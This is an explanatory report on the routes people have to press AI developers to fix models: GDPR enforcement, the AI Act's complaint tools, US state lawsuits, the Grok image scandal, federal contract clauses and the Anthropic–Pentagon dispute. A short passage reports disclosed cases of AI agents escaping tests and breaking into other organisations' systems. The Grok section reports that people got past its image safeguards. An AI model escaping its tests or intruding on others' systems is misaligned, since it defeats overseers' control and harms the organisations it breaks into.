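Web search is also a product change. It gives the model a current page to read before it answers, and it works best for people with accurate pages about them online. It would not help the tenant whose landlord asked a chatbot to summarise references, because the chatbot already had the correct text and misreported it. In the EU, the tenant might also have to complain about the landlord instead of the developer, because the landlord decided to put the references into the chatbot.

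Authorities have disagreed about whether a trained model contains personal data. Hamburg's regulator argued in 2024 that large language models do not store any, which would limit people's data rights to a model's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model. If a model's parameters contain personal data, a regulator has a stronger case for ordering the developer to change them.

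### The order that worked and the fine that failed

In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports about the bug, according to the Garante's *provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). At the end of the month the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users.

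ChatGPT returned about four weeks later with a privacy notice, an age check and a way for people to keep their data out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that people across the EU could opt out through a new form, and the Garante said that non-users could object too. OpenAI also agreed to erase inaccurate information on request, but said that correcting it was technically impossible. These were changes to the product, although objections can affect the data used to train later models.

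In its formal decision in November 2024, the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, had told people too little about this, had failed to report the bug properly and had lacked age checks. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

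Jurisdiction complicates complaints about OpenAI in Europe. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office usually leads cross-border cases. OpenAI set up an Irish company in February 2024, so complaints filed elsewhere may end up with Ireland's Data Protection Commission. noyb tried to avoid this by directing Holmen's complaint at OpenAI's American company.

Poland's data protection authority received a complaint about biographical details that ChatGPT had invented, and France's received at least five complaints about ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum found that by March 2026 no European authority other than Italy's Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

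The Irish regulator has influenced what data goes into models without fining anyone. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train on public posts by adults in Europe. Complaints that noyb had filed in 11 countries earlier that month may have added to the pressure. Meta started training almost a year later, after improving its notices and objection process and adding technical safeguards. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. These interventions protected people as a group, but neither corrected a false statement about anyone.

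### The AI Act's complaint forms

The AI Act distinguishes a model, which is the trained software, from a system, which is the product built around it, such as a chatbot with its screen, instructions and filters. In the summer of 2026 the Commission's AI Office published separate complaint channels for systems and models, and only the one for systems is open to the public.

The European Commission says any person or organisation can use the Complaint Tool for systems within the AI Office's remit. The remit covers most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other complaints. The tool does not accept complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of providers of general-purpose models.

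If ChatGPT failed to tell people they were talking to an AI, a user could complain through the tool, because this duty applies to the system and OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If the user suspected that OpenAI had not properly assessed the model's most serious risks, the tool would not accept the complaint, because that duty applies to the model.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes a separate channel for complaints about models. Only companies that build systems on someone else's model may use it, and they must explain why they qualify and give reasons for the complaint.

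| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Anyone | Systems within the AI Office's remit | No |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build on another company's model | Duties on general-purpose models | No |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with AI providers or deployers | Suspected violations seen from the inside | Yes |

People who complain to the AI Office about a system receive a reference number, and the Office will tell them if the complaint falls outside its remit. With their consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority. It does not promise to tell them what it found or did. The EU AI Act requires authorities to take complaints into account but does not give complainants the right to a decision.

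Insiders get better communication through the Whistleblower Tool. According to PPC Land, it has a secure inbox where they can follow a report's progress and answer questions without giving their names.

An affected person's complaint could reach the AI Office through the downstream channel if a deployer took it up. The deployer would have to identify itself in a complaint against a supplier it depends on, and that supplier could gain access to the file. Even then, the supplier's duties mostly concern documentation, copyright, security and the management of serious risks, and none of them requires a model to give accurate answers about a particular person.

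The patient with the false sentence in her medical notes would probably get no help from either complaint channel. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count as general-purpose, so she would have to try a national authority. A job applicant whose CV a model has ranked would face another obstacle, because the EU has postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027.

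### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission began enforcing the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. PPC Land reports that amendments to the Act added powers to inspect and seal premises, and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

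The Commission first used its powers to request information. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's in OpenAI's case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

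Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The cases will test how far the Act reaches, because it exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have less power over a model before its release, when a developer can change it most easily.

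### State attorneys general

Americans can complain about a chatbot to their state's attorney general, who may investigate or sue under consumer protection law. The attorney general acts for the state and does not represent the person who complained, but a complaint can still help to show a pattern.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The suits are separate but share long passages and the same lawyers. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly claim that OpenAI presented harmful products as safe, especially to parents. The harms they cite include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also object to OpenAI collecting children's data without proper consent and to flattery that they say keeps users dependent. Iowa added a separate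 claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

Consumer protection laws generally allow a state to seek civil penalties and a court order against the unlawful practice. What such an order would change depends on which claim succeeds:

- **Claims about safety.** OpenAI could comply by correcting its advertising, which would not change the model.
- **Children's data.** An order could require age checks and parental consent, and perhaps limit which conversations the company trains on.
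- **Flattery and dependence.** A court would have to order a change in how the chatbot behaves, probably through new instructions or retraining.

Winning on the first claim could therefore produce a large penalty without changing the answers. The advantage of a state suit for consumers is that the state usually doesn't have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular injury, which is the hardest part of many private suits.

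California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Courts usually respond to a public nuisance by ordering the removal of its cause, and such an order could cover OpenAI's testing and safeguards as well as its advertising. But courts have mostly applied the idea to things like pollution and lead paint, so California may struggle to show that developing a model is also a public nuisance.

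### Grok and the undressed photographs

In December 2025 xAI let all Grok users generate and edit images. On X, anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it. The people pictured had no part in the request, and many had just posted an ordinary photo. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, they included private women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly children.

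The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those appeared to be women, TechTarget reported. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more, based on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

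Authorities reacted unusually fast. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, India sent X a formal notice, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later.

| Date | Event | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
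| December 2025 | xAI opens image generation and editing to all users | |
| January 2026 | xAI limits the image tools to paying users | Access change |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens its investigation | |
| By 15 January | X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people | Product change |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |
| 3 February | Britain's privacy regulator opens an investigation | |
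| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation | |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue | |
| 2 December | An EU ban on "nudification" systems takes effect | |

The public outcry, the national blocks and Ofcom's questions clearly had an effect together, but they all came within about two weeks, so it is impossible to say which led to the January restrictions. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, presents the limit to paying users as a response to the backlash and the government action. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this limit "simply made that generation profitable".

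### What the re-tests found

Nine reporters soon tested the new restrictions, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They gave Grok a series of prompts, sometimes warning it that the person in the picture did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance. Comparable systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests, so such safeguards were technically possible.

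The restrictions reduced the flood of images from Grok's public account on X, the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* notes. But a reporter for The Verge still got Grok to undress him in photographs in its app, in its chat window on X and on its website, which didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports.

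xAI says that it acted promptly to tighten protections after people found ways to misuse the tool, and that it closes offenders' accounts and notifies the police.

This repair is easier to judge than most because outsiders could test it with only a photograph and a prompt. The tests cannot show whether xAI retrained the model or only filtered its output, but Grok's public account and its website behaved differently, which suggests that much of the change was in the products rather than the model.

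### Gaps in the regulators' reach

British law gave Ofcom much less power over Grok's website than over X, even though the same model could produce the same picture on both. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could therefore investigate how X handled the images, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service.

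The European Commission's investigation also concerns X, under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms would find it harder to leave a chatbot out of their assessments, and they would have to look for this kind of harm before users found it.

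The new EU ban goes further because it applies to AI systems directly. It covers systems designed to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The ban covers the website as well as X. A woman whom Grok undresses in a photograph could now probably use the AI Office's Complaint Tool, since xAI makes both Grok and its model. The ban is only days old, so nobody knows how quickly the AI Office will act on such a complaint.

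Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule while it was still failing to enforce existing ones. The criticism is fair in X's case, but the older rules in the Digital Services Act were written for platforms, and it is unclear whether they cover a chatbot used in private. The ban removes some of that doubt, but it will have little effect without enforcement.

### Speed, fairness and control

X announced its main restriction ten days after Ofcom first contacted it. Nine months later, Ofcom had not issued even provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The Commission's case was still undecided in early December. In January, the Commission had seen no need for immediate measures because X kept adjusting its filters, heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported. That confidence looked premature when Reuters published its re-test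 a week later.

Regulators can act faster, as Italy did in 2023, but a temporary ban takes a service away from people who have done nothing wrong. Ofcom can ask a court to block a website, but says the law sets a high bar because blocking affects free expression. Fair procedures also help a regulator's decision survive a court challenge. The failure of Italy's fine shows that a case can be lost on jurisdiction before a court considers the harm.

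A slow investigation can produce changes before it ends. While examining X, Ofcom discovered that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it, without being fined, though the possibility of a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue probably helped. Investors notice such risks too. Clubic reports that before its stock market flotation, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

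The age-check fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. After X repaired it, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and stopped examining several duties to protect children, including the duty to let people report content harmful to children and to deal with their complaints. Ofcom could return to that duty, but the people who had tried to complain had no say in the decision to narrow the case.

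Affected people also have little control over the remedy. Virginia is seeking $2,500 per wilful violation, the companies' improper gains and an order against further breaches. The women in the images may benefit from that order, but the penalties would go to the state. In the EU, people can complain about X to their country's Digital Services Coordinator, as IT-Online notes, but they cannot decide which safeguards a regulator demands.

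Jess Asato, a British member of parliament whose image Grok had sexualised, went to the High Court instead. In July, while Ofcom's investigation was still open, she asked the court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026).

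## How much can buyers demand of a developer?

A customer can refuse to buy a model unless the developer changes it, without proving harm in court or waiting for a regulator to investigate. Public bodies use some of the AI software they buy on people who never chose it, so a benefits agency could in principle set such conditions to protect its claimants. But the agency often buys from a reseller and has no contract with the developer, and its interests may differ from those of its claimants.

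### Where a buyer can apply pressure

Suppose an American federal agency wants software that summarises the medical evidence in disability claims. It has four opportunities to protect claimants:

1. In the tender, which invites suppliers to bid, the agency can ask for error rates on rare conditions as well as an overall rate.
2. Before choosing a supplier, it can test the products on old files that its staff have already checked.
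3. In the contract, it can require the supplier to report faults by a deadline, allow audits and repair what they find.
4. If the supplier doesn't comply, it can stop paying or refuse to renew.

Suppliers take such terms seriously mainly because they could lose the business. If a repair would cost the developer $5 million and the agency's contract brings in $2 million of profit, the developer would do better to lose the customer. If ten such agencies made the same demand, the developer would risk losing $20 million of profit, and the repair would be worth making. Agencies therefore gain from buying on common terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, has written a standard clause for AI.

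### The guidance on "unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December, the White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which tells agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for large language models must address two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers.

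Agencies must ask each supplier for the developer's usage policy, a summary of the model's training and test results, user guides and a way for users to send feedback. They may also ask for bias test results or details of any filters a reseller has added. If a supplier refuses to correct a breach of the principles, the agency can end the contract.

The feedback route is the closest thing to a complaints channel, but a "general inbox" satisfies the requirement, and only agency staff are guaranteed access to it. If a summary leaves out a diagnosis, a caseworker who notices could report a breach of the truth-seeking principle, but a claimant who lost benefits because of the omission has no right to do so. The guidance also doesn't require the supplier to reply to the caseworker.

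Hickok (2026) objects that suppliers evaluate their own models and that existing contracts receive little scrutiny. Agencies need to amend those contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director renews it.

An earlier memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), offers claimants more. It directs agencies to give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when AI plays a major part in important decisions about them. This duty falls on the agency. A successful appeal corrects the decision, but the developer may never hear that its model caused the mistake.

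### Following one clause upstream

GSA's clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), a contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model's answers less truthful or materially more biased, or that weakens the model's safeguards.

Suppose the agency buys its software from a reseller, which built it on a developer's model. The developer updates the model, and the summaries start to leave out symptoms of rare illnesses. The agency should receive a warning within a week, but several things could prevent this.

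The contract may not include the clause, and the clause doesn't generally cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. For example, if the agency had hired a firm to summarise the files and the firm's staff had used a chatbot, the agency might have no right to a warning.

The clause may bind the reseller but not the developer. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (October 2026) that contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop or run the model. But a firm counts as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. The clause therefore covers the developer if the reseller's software sends each claimant's file to the developer's servers, but not if the reseller runs an open-weight model on its own machines, because the developer then never handles the files.

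A developer that has accepted the clause may also see nothing to report. Its tests could show that the update made the model more accurate on average, while the errors about rare illnesses appear only in the agency's files. The developer would then depend on the reseller or the agency to find out about those errors.

If the warning gets through, the agency can suspend the model at any time. It can also run automated tests of the model's truthfulness, bias and safety. It cannot retrain the model, and nobody has to notify the claimants whose files the software has already misread.

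GSA's clause overrides conflicting terms of service between the agency and the reseller, but it doesn't change the reseller's contract with a developer that hasn't accepted the clause. Vought acknowledges in his December guidance that when an agency buys through a third party, changes to the product depend on the developer's "willingness" to cooperate. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) advises resellers to write the government's requirements into their own contracts with developers, but a small reseller that signed up online has little leverage to insist on this.

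### How suppliers softened the terms

The clause treated developers differently in each version. In March 2026, GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* defined a "service provider" as a firm that provides, operates or licenses an AI system without being a party to the contract, and made the contractor responsible for that firm's compliance. The June draft made the developer one of four roles with their own duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. GSA deleted all four roles from the final version.

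The chipmaker Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". This is reasonable for a developer that has published its weights and doesn't know who is running them. But it means that the company best placed to correct a fault in the model may have no duty to do so.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir and Microsoft had major objections too. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) notes that the final version contains changes industry groups had asked for. Suppliers persuaded even the US government, one of the world's largest buyers, to rewrite part of its standard contract.

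Campaign groups won changes as well. GSA dropped a requirement for models to produce output for "all lawful purposes", according to the privacy group EPIC (2026), and cut most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that an official could still use this wording to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor". The government also keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people.

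Their concern applies to any powerful buyer. If an agency can make a developer correct errors about disabled claimants, it can probably also press the developer to make a model's answers suit the government's politics.

### European templates and a city's contract terms

The EU has voluntary template clauses that public bodies can add to their contracts for buying AI. A group of public buyers updated them in March 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest, according to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The high-risk version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it is a work in progress and not the Commission's official position.

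In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticises the templates for setting no substantive limits on how suppliers develop and use AI. The buyer has to write these limits, and a small town without technical staff may not know what to ask for. The templates also leave liability to the main contract.

The EU's 2023 contract templates grew out of terms that the city of Amsterdam had written for buying algorithmic systems. Amsterdam wanted suppliers to give it enough information to explain to residents how the software had reached a decision about them. The templates included a similar duty: if the public body asked, the supplier had to help explain an outcome to the person concerned, including the main factors behind it and what would have produced a different result.

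This could help a claimant more than an inbox for agency staff would, because someone who knows the deciding factor can try to show it was wrong. But the claimant has to go through the public body, and the supplier may not be the developer.

| Text | Whom it binds | What comes closest to helping an affected person | Must the developer act on that person's complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, April 2025 | Federal agencies | Human review and appeal | No |
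| US guidance, December 2025 | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | A feedback address for agency staff | No |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Contractors, and subcontractors that handle government data | Notice to the government of harmful changes | No |
| EU templates | Buyers and suppliers that adopt them | Help for the buyer in explaining a decision | No |
| Amsterdam's terms | Suppliers to the city | Help for the city in explaining a decision | No |

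A public agency could add the missing duty to its contract with the supplier. The contract could require the supplier to accept reports from anyone the agency uses the software on, reply within 30 days and tell the developer about faults in the model. The claimant usually couldn't enforce such a term, but the agency could withhold payment if the supplier ignored it.

### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

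The largest public dispute between a buyer and a developer was over a demand to loosen safeguards. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Under Anthropic's terms, the military could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

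In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

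The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordering all federal agencies to stop using its products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures, which went far beyond cancelling a contract.

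Elected governments are accountable for how their armed forces operate, and a military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can refuse lawful uses. On the other hand, a company may reasonably decline to sell its product for uses it considers dangerous, and a government that dislikes its terms can buy from someone else. Anthropic argues that the designation was a pretext to punish it for keeping its safety limits and violated its rights to free speech and due process.

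Courts have reached different results on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the department's other designation. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national-security risk. The dissenting judge disagreed about whether the law's definition of a supply-chain risk covered Anthropic.

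On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

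The department did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, but it found another supplier. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work on the day of the deadline. Replacing Claude took longer. The department gave itself up to 180 days to remove the software and required Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out the contradiction between calling Claude a security risk and insisting that the company keep supplying it.

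The civilian side of the government has since moved the other way. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that on 27 October GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, which offers agencies a 40% discount on use of Claude with no minimum purchase. An agency with no spending commitment can leave easily, but if it spends little, Anthropic has little reason to change a model for it.

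### The ChatGPT boycott

OpenAI's deal with the department angered many of its customers. On 28 February, the day after the announcement, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day, according to Sensor Tower data in Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). ChatGPT's downloads fell 13%, while Claude's rose 51%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store increased by 775% and that Claude became the most popular iPhone app.

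These percentages compare one day with another and do not show how many customers OpenAI lost for good. Someone who deletes the app may still have a subscription or reinstall it a week later. QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants. That total covers people who cancelled subscriptions, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott on social media, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them had quit, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

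The protest still seems to have had an effect. Within days, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn’t have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. The press was also criticizing OpenAI at the time, so the uninstalls may not have been the only cause. The concession restricts what one customer may do and does not alter the model. It also does not protect people abroad, who could be surveilled without ever having had a ChatGPT account to cancel.

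### Schools that stopped using AI

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI. New York City's moratorium covers elementary and middle schools and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, two-thirds of its enrolment, according to *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (Klein, 2026). Los Angeles announced one for all students. *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) reports that parents had complained that schools were experimenting on children with unproven technology.

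There is no public sign yet that a developer has changed a model because of these limits. OpenAI launched its teen version of ChatGPT before the districts made their decisions, so those decisions cannot explain it. Only three months have passed, and developers also have reason to wait because both districts reconsidered earlier restrictions within months. Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a looser policy, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

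The financial pressure may also be modest. Many of the New York pupils are too young to have their own ChatGPT accounts, and older pupils can still use chatbots at home. A district that wanted a particular improvement could have more influence if it named a condition for returning, such as an independent test of how often a tutoring product gives wrong answers. The developer would then know how to win the pupils back.

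### What makes a threat work

Spending power alone doesn't give a buyer control over a developer. The Defense Department could offer or withhold far more money than any ChatGPT subscriber, but it asked Anthropic to abandon limits the company considered essential. The boycotters wanted a change OpenAI could make by editing a contract. Retraining a model costs more and could make its answers worse for other customers, so a developer has more reason to resist a demand for it.

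Buyers can also demand more if they have a good alternative. ChatGPT users could switch to Claude in minutes, but an agency that has connected a model to its case files and trained thousands of staff to use it would need months, and the developer knows this. The agency can keep some leverage by insisting from the start on software that works with several models and on the right to take its data elsewhere. But switching only helps claimants if the new model makes fewer of the errors that harmed them, which the agency won't know unless it tests for those errors.

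Buyers of open-weight models have the least influence, because the developer may not earn anything from them and so loses nothing if they leave.

### Whose interests does the buyer serve?

Buyers sometimes want the same thing as the people affected. Doctors and patients both want drug names to be right, and Nabla corrected its model after doctors complained about two drug names. A clinic can also be sued over a serious mistake, which gives it a financial reason to demand accuracy.

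Employers and job applicants have less in common. Suppose 500 people apply for five jobs, and the software wrongly rejects 20 of the 100 who are well qualified. The employer still has 80 good candidates and may be happy with the product. Those 20 applicants have lost their chance, and the employer will probably never learn that they were qualified. If most of them are disabled, the employer could be breaking discrimination law, but it would have to look for the pattern to find it.

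A benefits agency can even gain from an error. If its software wrongly refuses 100 people $10,000 a year each, the agency saves $1 million a year until they appeal. It has a legal duty to pay valid claims, and its staff may care a lot about doing so. But an agency under pressure to cut spending may write a tender that sets a strict limit on wrongful payments and none on wrongful refusals.

Students' interests can differ from their school's and from one another's. The New York moratorium covers AI that students use themselves, so it may not help a student whose teacher marks essays with faulty software. It could also take a helpful tool away from a student who struggles to read, unless the district makes an exception.

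Buyers are therefore most useful to affected people when mistakes also harm the buyers. A public body can give the supplier some of the same incentive to avoid mistakes by paying it less if too many refusals are overturned on appeal. It can also ask disabled claimants or their organisations to help write the tender and choose the test cases. If it publishes the test results, claimants can check whether anyone tested the software on people like them.

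## Who has no way to reach the developer?

An agency's buying power helps a benefits claimant only if the agency uses it on her behalf. Many people can't count on even that help, and the channels for reaching developers fail them at different points.

| Who | Where the channels fail |
|---|---|
| People who don't know that AI was involved, or whose deployer doesn't name its supplier | They cannot tell which company to complain to |
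| Applicants, tenants and claimants whom a deployer's system has judged | A challenge usually stops at the deployer or its software supplier |
| People harmed with an open-weight model | The developer cannot recall the model or ban the person running it |
| People in countries where the developer has no office | No local regulator or court has a hold on the developer |
| Civilians harmed by military use | Secrecy hides what the model did, and the law protects those who used it |

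### People who cannot name the company

Disclosure rules tend to require organisations to tell people that a system exists, but not who made it. New York City requires employers to warn job applicants at least ten business days before screening them with certain automated tools, and to publish a summary of a bias audit. The warning doesn't have to name the tool's maker. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices from 13. The others may have been complying, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or heavily influence human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer used AI.

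The EU AI Act gives people a right to complain to an authority and, when a high-risk system's output has seriously affected them, a right to an explanation from the deployer. Lawmakers added both rights after the first draft, as Pi and Proctor describe. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision but need not say whose model the system uses. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but the EU has postponed its rules for these systems to 2027.

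European privacy law may be more useful for identifying the developer. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people who ask who has received their personal data are generally entitled to the recipients' names, not just a description such as "IT companies". Suppose a letting agency puts a tenant's references into a chatbot. The tenant could ask the agency who received them and might learn the name of the software supplier, then of the developer. But the tenant would first have to suspect that the agency had shared the references. And if the supplier runs an open-weight model itself, the developer doesn't receive the data, so it wouldn't be named as a recipient.

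### Applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, an American supplier, and that every one rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. His case, *Mobley v. Workday*, shows that a rejected applicant can take a complaint as far up the supply chain as the software supplier.

Workday's software includes a feature that compares an applicant's CV with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. A court has allowed applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). They can sue over what Workday's own AI does, but not over screening by criteria that an employer chose. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective claim of age discrimination.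 In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up this group and to refuse wider class actions, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

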